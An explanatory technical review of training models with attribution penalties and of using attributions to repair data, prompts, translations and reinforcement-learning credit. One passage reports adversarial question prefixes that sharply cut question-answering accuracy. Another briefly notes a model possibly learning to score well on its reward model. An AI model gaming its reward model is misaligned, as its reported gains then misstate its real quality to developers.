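Suppose a linear classifier reads the positive review "Streep is superb". It gives "superb" a weight of 1, "Streep" a weight of 2 and "is" a weight of 0. The logit is 3, so the probability of "positive" is 0.953 and the prediction error is 0.049. The developer thinks an actor's name shouldn't count and sets the target for "Streep" to 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.4$, and the total loss is 0.449.

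Raising the weight of either "superb" or "Streep" lowers the prediction error at a rate of 0.047, but raising the weight of "Streep" also increases the penalty at a rate of 0.4. After one training step with a learning rate of 1, "superb" has a weight of 1.05 and "Streep" has a weight of 1.65. The prediction error rises slightly to 0.065, but the total loss falls to 0.337.

Weights of 3 for "superb" and 0 for "Streep" would give the original prediction with no penalty. Both sets of weights fit the label equally well, but they can give different predictions for a new review. If "dull" has a weight of −1, the original classifier gives "Streep is dull" a 0.73 probability of being positive, and the alternative gives it 0.27.

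In a linear model, a word's attribution is its weight times its input, so a lower score for "Streep" means the model relies on the name less. A deep network's attributions, however, can change without its behaviour changing, as Wang and colleagues showed with manipulated classifiers.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient with respect to the input. For each training example, a person marks the input numbers that should not matter by setting $A_d = 1$, and the penalty is

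$$\lambda \sum_d \left( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

They report that log probabilities worked best in practice, possibly because they keep the penalty substantial even when the classifier is confident. In the Streep example, the classifier is already confident, so the gradient of the probability itself with respect to "Streep" is only 0.09, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is −1.8.

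Ross and colleagues' first experiment used small images that either of two rules could classify. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. When the researchers penalised the gradients at the corner pixels, the network learned the other rule. Both rules fit the labels perfectly, so the result supports the premise that labels alone don't determine which rule a network learns. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5 per cent of the data, was enough to cause the switch, and 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images.

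A second experiment added a shortcut to pictures of handwritten digits. Each training picture had a grey square in one corner, and the square's shade depended on the digit. In the test pictures the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training but 55 per cent on the test. Penalising the gradients in the square raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the same as the network reached on pictures without squares.

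In that experiment, the researchers knew which input was misleading and designed the test so that relying on it would lower accuracy. Their text experiment, on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, had less encouraging results. They had no marks for these posts, so they trained a series of classifiers, penalising each for relying on the inputs that earlier ones had relied on most. The important words changed from one classifier to the next and mostly remained intuitive, but test accuracy was unstable.

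The shortcut also makes $\lambda$ harder to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, accuracy may be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equal.

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* shows theoretically that constraints on explanations can reduce a model class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. A less flexible class needs fewer examples to rule out bad models. In the colour experiment, penalising reliance on everything except the corners let the network reach 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. But penalising reliance on the corners forced the network to learn the harder rule and lowered accuracy when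 there were few examples, so a constraint saves data only if the models it leaves are easy enough to learn.

### Neutral scores for identity terms

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) applied the idea to a known fault in toxicity classifiers. The paper's ordinary classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Insulting comments in the training data often contained the word "gay", so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

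They penalised the model when the integrated-gradients scores of listed identity terms differed from zero. The model was a small convolutional network, trained on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7 per cent of them toxic. To measure bias, they filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity terms. For each term, they took the difference between its false-alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. They did the same for the rate of missed toxic sentences.

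| | F1, Wikipedia comments | False-alarm gap, templates | Missed-toxicity gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing all the terms with one token necessarily removes the gaps, but it hurts performance on real comments. The penalty nearly removes the gaps without hurting performance. Accuracy on the Wikipedia comments was 95.8 per cent with the penalty, compared with 95.5 per cent for ordinary training. The model trained with the penalty gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144.

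These results are good evidence that a penalty can change which words a model uses. The templates test behaviour directly by swapping only the identity term in a sentence, so they don't depend on any attribution method being right. However, the network was shallow, and it only had to learn to ignore a short list of words.

People also can't always know in advance whether a word on the list should matter, because that can depend on the sentence. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity term such as "gay" even when the writer uses it as an insult.

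Penalising attributions also slows training, because the attribution already contains a gradient, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. Integrated gradients with 50 steps increased the training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes, and using 10 steps reduced it to 6 minutes.

### Learning from marked words

Rationales, the words that a human annotator marks as the reason for a label, provide more detailed targets. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often take a shortcut and guess the label from the second sentence alone.

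One sentence pair is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. The words "dog" (in both sentences), "swims" and "sleeping" match the explanation, so each of these four words gets a target attention weight of 0.25, and every other word gets 0. Training penalizes the squared difference between these targets and the classification token's attention weights in the last layer. Supervising three of the layer's heads worked better than supervising all twelve.

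| BERT's accuracy, average of 25 runs | Ordinary training | With supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set (same source as training) | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI pairs that the shortcut gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS, built to defeat simple rules | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, written to be difficult | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but consistent, except on ANLI. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence. Training on the shuffled targets gave 89.50 per cent on SNLI, lower than ordinary training. The benefit therefore depended on which words the annotators chose, not just on constraining attention.

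In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied more ways of setting up the penalty. They combined three attribution methods with six measures of distance from the rationale, and tested the resulting models on datasets not used in training. For sentiment, they trained on short film reviews (SST) and tested on product, restaurant and long film reviews. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for sentence pairs. Its results use the average absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale as the penalty, which worked best for sentiment.

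| | SST (trained on) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (trained on) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Penalty on gradient × input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Penalty on attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |

Joshi and colleagues found no significant gain on the datasets used for training, but large gains on some other datasets. The results depended heavily on the distance measure. For example, requiring only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones lowered accuracy on Movies to 84.5 per cent when the attribution was gradient × input.

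Each average comes from only three training runs, and on Movies the scores of the models trained without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained the same kind of model fifteen times. On Movies, the penalty on attention raised the average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1, and the penalty on gradient × input raised it only to 91.1. Chance could explain even the larger gain. Much of the original improvement seems to have come from unlucky runs without the penalty.

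### What people can tell a model

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) is about when explanations can help a model at all. Explanations here are the data one might collect by asking a person why an input has its label. A model can receive such data as an input, as a target to predict or as a prior on how it should behave. Explanation regularisation uses the data as a prior. Hase and Bansal raise the possibility that, for some tasks, people can't tell a model anything about the task that it doesn't already know.

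Hase and Bansal tested a method that looks up relevant explanations and adds them to the input. According to Stacey and colleagues, it brought no significant gain on e-SNLI. Hase and Bansal concluded that the dataset did not meet the conditions their method needs, one of which is that an explanation for one example must be relevant to others. "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", for instance, has little relevance to a sentence pair without dogs, sleep or swimming. Stacey and colleagues' gains on the same dataset show that explanations can still work as targets for attention when adding them to the input doesn't help.

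For sentiment, a general list of important words may give about the same accuracy as marking the words in each review. Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual marks with a dictionary of sentiment words, treating every listed word as important wherever it appeared. With the penalty on gradient × input, accuracy was 95.8 per cent on Movies and 94.1 on Yelp, compared with 95.5 and 94.6 with individual marks. However, a dictionary that marks "good" as important doesn't show how to interpret "not good". On artificial sentences that tested specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors, only one of the models trained with the dictionary did better on average than a model with no penalty.

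### Whether better scores mean different reasons

Gains on new datasets don't prove that the models came to rely on the marked words. Earlier studies had mostly checked this with the same attribution method used in the training penalty, so the models had already been trained to do well on the test. Ferreira and colleagues also used methods that played no part in training.

They trained on SST reviews and guided the model with one of three attributions: the attention weights of the top layer, attention rollout, or gradient × input. They then scored the models with all three and with two other methods, ALTI and the related DecompX. They measured plausibility by AUC, the percentage chance that a word in the rationale gets a higher score than a word outside it.

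They also trained the models in two ways. Joint training minimises the usual sum of prediction error and penalty, with $\lambda$ chosen for good classification. Constrained training minimises the prediction error while keeping the penalty close to the lowest value the model can reach when trained on the penalty alone. The first four columns of the table give the plausibility of each method's scores on SST, and the last gives F1 averaged over four unseen review datasets.

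| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | F1, unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
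| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention scores but barely changed that of the scores from rollout, gradient × input and DecompX. The plausibility of ALTI's scores rose a little, from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training reduced the penalty without changing the evidence behind the predictions.

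A transformer can easily satisfy a penalty on its attention while still relying on the wrong words. Suppose the penalty requires the classification token to attend only to "superb" in the top layer. By then, the vector at "superb" may already contain information about "Streep" that lower layers moved there. The penalty can fall to zero while the prediction still depends on the name. Ferreira and colleagues found that the plausibility of attention improved only in the top layer.

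Rollout and gradient × input cover all the layers, so their scores are harder to improve in this way. Joint training hardly improved them, because a larger improvement would have lowered classification accuracy too much. Constrained training improved the scores of every method, including these two. The models it produced probably did rely more on the marked words, but they also did worst on new datasets.

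The results for joint training on rollout fit the usual explanation of the gains just as poorly. F1 on unseen data rose by 0.8 points, almost as much as with attention, yet none of the attributions changed noticeably. Joint training also made results on new datasets vary less between runs, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one of its benefits is producing fewer models that generalise badly. Across individual models, plausibility also did not predict performance on unseen data.

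In these experiments, penalising attributions either left the model relying on largely the same words or changed which words it relied on and made its predictions worse. This is strong evidence against the standard account of why explanation regularisation helps, but it doesn't show that relying on the right words is harmful. The constraint was extreme because it pushed the model to ignore every unmarked word, even though words like "but" and "hardly" can carry evidence that an annotator didn't mark. A more moderate constraint might work better.

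The study also used other attribution methods to judge reliance, and those methods have faults too. Changing the unmarked words and measuring the effect on predictions would have been a more direct test, as Liu and Avci's templates were. The study also covers only one model and one task. On sentence pairs, Stacey and colleagues supervised only the last layer, but attention also changed in the layer below, where the share on the first sentence rose from 31 to about 54 per cent. That is hard to explain if training had merely adjusted the top layer to satisfy the penalty.

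### Training on the model's own scores

A model can also be trained on its own attributions, without people marking the important words. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) proposed REGEX, which computes integrated-gradients scores for each text and masks the lowest-scoring words. It then pushes the model's attention towards the scores, for both the full and the masked text. REGEX also trains the model to be robust by penalising large gradients and teaching it to keep the same prediction when small disturbances are added to the embeddings.

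The goal is more faithful explanations rather than better predictions. On IMDB reviews, the sufficiency of DeepLIFT's scores rose from 0.36 to 0.80 and their comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.62 (Li and colleagues rescale both measures so that higher is better). Random scores barely improved on this dataset, so the gain was specific to the attribution. But on one set of Amazon reviews, the sufficiency of DeepLIFT's scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82, while the sufficiency of random scores rose from 0.16 to 0.52. About half of DeepLIFT's gain there seems to come from the model handling missing text better, whichever words are missing.

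Most of the improvement comes from the robustness training. Removing it lowered DeepLIFT's sufficiency on SST from 0.71 to 0.42, while removing the guidance from attributions lowered it only to 0.64.

REGEX hardly improved prediction quality. It had a higher F1 than ordinary training on four of six datasets when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but a lower F1 in nine of twelve tests on a different dataset. Most of the differences were small. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the method adds no outside knowledge about which words should matter. If a classifier gives "Streep" a high score, training its attention to match that score reinforces the shortcut.

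### More data and larger models

Liu and Avci also used their penalty to make the classifier rely more on certain words, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. This greatly improved accuracy when they used 1 or 5 per cent of the training data. The advantage shrank as they added data, because the ordinary classifier learned to rely on those words without the penalty. With little data, even a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than both classifiers, so the penalty mostly served to give the network a word list.

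Pretraining on large amounts of text could similarly make such help unnecessary, as Hase and Bansal's suggestion implies. In one comparison, Stacey and colleagues' supervision improved BERT (109 million weights) by 0.40 points on SNLI and DeBERTa (409 million) by 0.10. They point out that DeBERTa had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the supervision removed about 4 per cent of BERT's errors and only 1.3 per cent of DeBERTa's.

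Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially as DeBERTa differs from BERT in design as well as size. Stacey and colleagues also measured DeBERTa's gain only on SNLI, its training dataset, while BERT's largest gains were on other datasets. DeBERTa is the largest single model in any of these experiments, so they don't show whether language models with billions of weights would benefit too.

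## Using attributions to repair data, inputs and rewards

Explanation regularisation trains a model to produce better attributions, but the attribution scores can improve while the reasons for the model's predictions stay the same. A developer can instead use the scores to decide what else to change. For example, the developer might write a harder test question, disable part of the network, shorten a prompt, choose a different translation from several candidates, or reward each token of an answer separately. The developer can judge the result of each of these changes without relying on the attributions.

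### Questions that a model barely reads

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used integrated gradients to look for faults in three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages of text. The image system chose from 3,000 possible answers and got 61.1 per cent of the validation questions right. For the baseline, the researchers kept the image and replaced the question with padding, so the scores divided up only the question's contribution.

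The system correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The system gave the same answer when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and even when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

To measure this fault across the dataset, they found the words that most often had the highest score in a question and deleted all other words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. The word accounts for only part of this, because the system kept 44.3 per cent of its original accuracy with no question at all.

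The scores also helped the researchers write phrases that would make the system fail. They built harmless prefixes from generic words with high scores and compared them with prefixes built from words with low scores.

| Prefix added to every question | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
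| Right with all three of these | 19.0 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |
| Right with all three of these | 46.9 |

The gap between 19.0 and 46.9 per cent is good evidence that the scores identified words that influenced the answers. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers wrote only six prefixes and the two groups also differ in other ways, such as length.

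The table system turns a question into a series of operations on a table. Adding similar prefixes to the questions lowered its accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it used an operation that picks the first row. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations by rank. On a set of altered tables, its accuracy fell to 23 per cent.

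For the passage system, Mudrakarta and colleagues improved an existing attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. The attack was 50 per cent more likely to succeed if the added sentence included the question's highest-scoring nouns. They suggest repairing such systems with better training data or a different network design, but they left the networks' weights unchanged. Their study therefore shows that attributions can find faults, but it does not test whether finding them leads to a better model.

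### Switching off a faulty feature

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) had people repair the model itself. The classifiers were small convolutional networks whose last hidden layer had 30 features, each responding to phrases of two to four words. For each feature, *FIND* used LRP to identify the training phrases that activated it most, and displayed them as a word cloud. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

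Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, if any. That cloud would reveal a fault if the network treated the feature as evidence of negative sentiment, or if the task was to sort products into categories. The remedy is to disable the feature with a mask:

$$p = \text{softmax}((W \odot Q)\,f + b)$$

Here $f$ holds the feature values, $W$ the weights of the last layer and $b$ its biases. The mask $Q$ starts with a 1 for every weight, and disabling a feature sets its column to 0. Suppose a feature for "superb" adds 1 to the logit for "positive" and a feature for "Streep" adds 2. Masking the "Streep" feature lowers the logit from 3 to 1. The last layer is then retrained on the original data, with the mask and the earlier layers fixed.

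A mask is harder to get around than a penalty on attention, because the earlier layers can't learn to send the same information by another route. But if another feature also responds to "Streep", the last layer can give that feature more weight.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that people improved classifiers trained on biased data or on data that differed from the test data. The repair applies to every text the model classifies, whereas correcting one prediction at a time may fix only similar cases.

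Attribution was easy in these networks because each feature takes its value from a single phrase, which LRP returns. The final vector of the smaller BERT has 768 entries, so ten judgements on each would mean 7,680 in total instead of 300. A single entry may also respond to many unrelated patterns, which would make its word cloud hard to interpret.

### Cutting a prompt before answering again

Users of a language model usually can't repair its features, but they can change its prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with AT2, which uses attention weights to predict how much an answer depends on each part of the prompt. They tested it on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages and the prompt also includes irrelevant passages. The model first answers with all the passages in the prompt. AT2 then scores each passage, and the model answers again using only the $k$ highest-scoring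 passages.

Across 4,000 questions, this improved the average F1, here the overlap between the model's short answer and the correct one. It helped more than choosing passages by average attention or by a linear fit to 32 removal trials. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the size of the gains only in a chart. Most of the extra computation is in generating the second answer.

Some of the gain may come from the shorter prompt, because language models often struggle to find relevant information in a long one. When the model received only the two relevant passages, it did substantially better than with the full prompt. But AT2 beat the other two methods when all three kept the same number of passages, so the choice of passages matters as well.

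Keeping random passages would be a poor control because it would usually remove some of the evidence. A random choice of four passages out of ten includes both relevant ones only 13 per cent of the time. A more informative control would choose passages by their similarity to the question, without using the model's internals. If this worked as well as AT2, the benefit would come from removing irrelevant text, and attribution would be just one way to find that text.

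The procedure also depends on the first answer. If an irrelevant passage caused a mistake in that answer, AT2 may correctly give the passage a high score. The model then receives that passage again, possibly without the one that would have corrected the mistake.

### Catching invented translations

Attributions can also help choose between outputs. A machine translation system sometimes produces a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source, which researchers call a hallucination. The system predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already written, so an attribution can show how much of the prediction came from the source.

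*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) measured this share with an extended version of ALTI. To provoke hallucinations, the researchers inserted an unknown-word token into the translation written so far. They counted a case as a hallucination only if the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, was at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. During these hallucinations, the system made little use of the source.

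*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) uses a low source share as a warning sign. Suppose a system translates the German note "Hotel ruhig billig" ("hotel quiet cheap") as "hotel quiet":

| Output word | From "Hotel" | From "ruhig" | From "billig" | From earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hotel" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "quiet" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

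The source share is 0.85, so this is probably not a hallucination. A share of 0.2 would mean the system was continuing its own text and relying little on the source.

This detector did about twice as well as earlier methods on the most severe type of hallucination. To repair a flagged translation, the system can generate several alternatives and keep the one with the highest source share. Human annotators found that this reduced hallucinations about as much as choosing with COMET-QE, a separate model that estimates translation quality. Choosing with LaBSE, an external model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages, worked significantly better.

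White-box scores are therefore most useful for languages that the external models don't cover. A high source share also doesn't show that the translation is correct, because a system that translates "ruhig" as "loud" may draw on the source just as much as one that translates it as "quiet".

The source share also fails to detect omissions. In the example, it is high even though the translation leaves out "billig". *HalOmi* (2023), a set of human-annotated translations for testing such detectors, includes a variant of the score that measures how much the translation used each source word. With this variant, the average of 0.10 for "billig" would indicate that the word was left out.

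### A separate reward for each token

Attributions can also change what a language model learns from its own answers. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a reward $r$. For a maths problem, this might be 1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

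Training then makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, training reinforces any pointless detour in the correct answer and penalizes every token in a wrong answer, even if the only mistake was one digit.

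Three methods from 2026 use attributions to divide credit less evenly. One appeared at a computer vision conference, and the other two are preprints. Nearly all the evidence for each method comes from its own developers.

### Credit from the gradient of a reward model

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge each step of a solution. They treat this model as the network to be explained. The output is its reward for a step, and the inputs are the tokens of the solution. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), gives token $i$ the score

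$$I_i = g_i \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{pad}})$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$. This is gradient × input with the padding token as the baseline instead of zero. It estimates how much the reward would fall if padding replaced the token.

P2T then gives each token the reward of its step, $R_s$, plus a bonus proportional to the size of its score:

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j} |I_j|}\, R_s$$

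The sum covers the tokens of the step, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Training uses $A + R_i$ in place of $A$. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.8 and three tokens with scores of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 1.04, 0.92 and 0.84. The second token made the step worse, but it gets more credit than the third, which had little effect, because the formula ignores signs. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the signs, but its average accuracy was 52.6 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for the version that ignores them.

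These are the averages over seven maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 7 billion weights:

| Training | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.3 |
| GRPO with uniform credit | 48.0 |
| With a reward for each step | 50.6 |
| With P2T's token rewards | 53.8 |

Adding a second network's judgement of each step produced 2.6 points of the 5.8-point total gain, and dividing that judgement among tokens produced the other 3.2. P2T beat plain GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and each model's average gain was between 2.5 and 9.4 points. These larger comparisons don't separate the effects of the two changes.

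The choice of baseline affects accuracy here too. Accuracy was 51.4 per cent with an all-zero embedding instead of padding, and 50.3 per cent with the marker that ends a response, slightly worse than using the step rewards without any attribution. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker is a bad choice because it signals a finished response, which is related to what the reward model judges.

The 3.2-point gain from token credit is surprisingly large for such a small change. The bonuses in a step always add up to half the step's reward, so in a step of 100 tokens, the average bonus is only 0.5 per cent of what every token already receives, though a few tokens may get much more. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is chance.

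### Credit for changes that training can make

Training can only make a token more or less likely relative to the other tokens the model might have written. It can't replace the token with padding. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how the reward would respond to a shift in these relative likelihoods.

They use a reward model that scores the whole response. Let $v(b)$ be the dot product of its gradient at a position with the embedding of candidate token $b$. A higher $v(b)$ means that the reward model would probably prefer $b$ there. Subtracting the average of $v$, weighted by the language model's probabilities $p$, gives $C(b)$. The credit for the token $a$ that the model actually wrote is

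$$d = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[p(a)\,C(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2\, C(b)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. Suppose there are only two candidates, $v$ is 2 for the written token and 0 for the other, and $\sigma$ is 1. If both had a probability of 0.5, the credit is 0.5. If the written token already had a probability of 0.99, the credit is only 0.0004, because training can hardly make it more likely. The method resembles contrastive attribution, with all the alternatives serving as foils.

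A softmax turns the credits into weights for the advantage:

$$A_t = A \cdot T\, \text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t / \tau)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. For three tokens with $A\,d_t/\tau$ equal to 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. The weights always average 1, so the method redistributes the advantage without changing its total. In one response that identified a search engine from insufficient clues, the method assigned extra blame to the word "Google".

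Hu and colleagues compared the method with P2T and uniform credit on Qwen3-14B-Base, which had received only light training on example responses. The scores are the percentages of responses that a judge preferred to a reference response:

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Direction-aware credit | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| Same weights, shuffled among tokens | 32.6 | 27.0 |

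Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, which is good evidence that the gain depends on which tokens get the credit. P2T did no better than uniform credit here, but this doesn't refute its results in mathematics, because P2T was designed for a reward at every step and this test had only one reward per response.

The new method had the highest average on all four measures in each of four settings, but some of the gains were small. For the version of Qwen3-14B that already followed instructions, the AlpacaEval score rose from 72.8 to 73.7, less than the standard deviation of 1.6 across the method's three runs. With the base version of Llama 3.1, the reward model's score rose from 4.6 to 11.8, while the AlpacaEval score rose only from 9.7 to 12.6. Llama may have learned partly to score well on that particular reward model.

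### Credit from attention flow

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) propose FlowTracer in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*. FlowTracer assigns credit using the attention of the language model being trained, so it doesn't need a reward model. It builds a graph with an edge from each token $i$ to every later token $k$. The edge's weight $W_{ik}$ is the attention from $k$ to $i$, averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers.

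Many edges lead to text that the answer never draws on. FlowTracer therefore works backward from the answer to find how much of each token's influence reaches it, and adjusts the edges accordingly:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

with $h = 1$ at the answer. Suppose two intermediate tokens, B and C, each pay 0.5 of their attention to the question, and the answer pays 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C. Then $h$ is 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.5 for the question. The adjusted edges from the question are 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C, so B carries 80 per cent of the flow. Like CAGE, the method adds up indirect paths through generated text.

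The 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow then count 1.5 times as much in the GRPO objective. Dong and colleagues also gave the extra weight to tokens chosen in other ways. These are average accuracies for Qwen3-8B on five maths benchmarks, with two limits on the length of the text:

| Tokens with extra weight | About 1,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4 | 50.3 |
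| Random | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Largest gradients | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Most attention | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Most flow | 43.4 | 52.5 |

The random choice shows that the extra weight alone hardly helps. The method outperforms plain attention by about two points and adds only 2 to 5 per cent to the training time.

A masking test supports the choice of tokens. Blocking attention to the 20 per cent of tokens with the most flow changed the final answer on 45.9 per cent of school maths problems. The figure was 29.5 per cent when the same share of tokens was chosen at random, and 14.9 per cent when the tokens with the least flow were blocked.

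However, many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, giving extra weight only to such delimiters raised accuracy from 37.1 to 38.8 per cent, most of the gain from the full method, which reached 39.4. Dong and colleagues explain that the model gathers information at these tokens and passes it on to later ones. That would make them important to the computation, but it's less clear what the model learns from a larger reward for a line break, which is rarely why an answer is right or wrong.

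The results are also sensitive to the size of the extra weight. On Qwen3-4B, raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered accuracy to 33.3 per cent, well below the accuracy with uniform credit. Dong and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

FlowTracer also penalizes high-flow tokens more when the final answer is wrong. A correct intermediate step can carry a lot of flow to a wrong answer, and training then discourages it more than uniform credit would.
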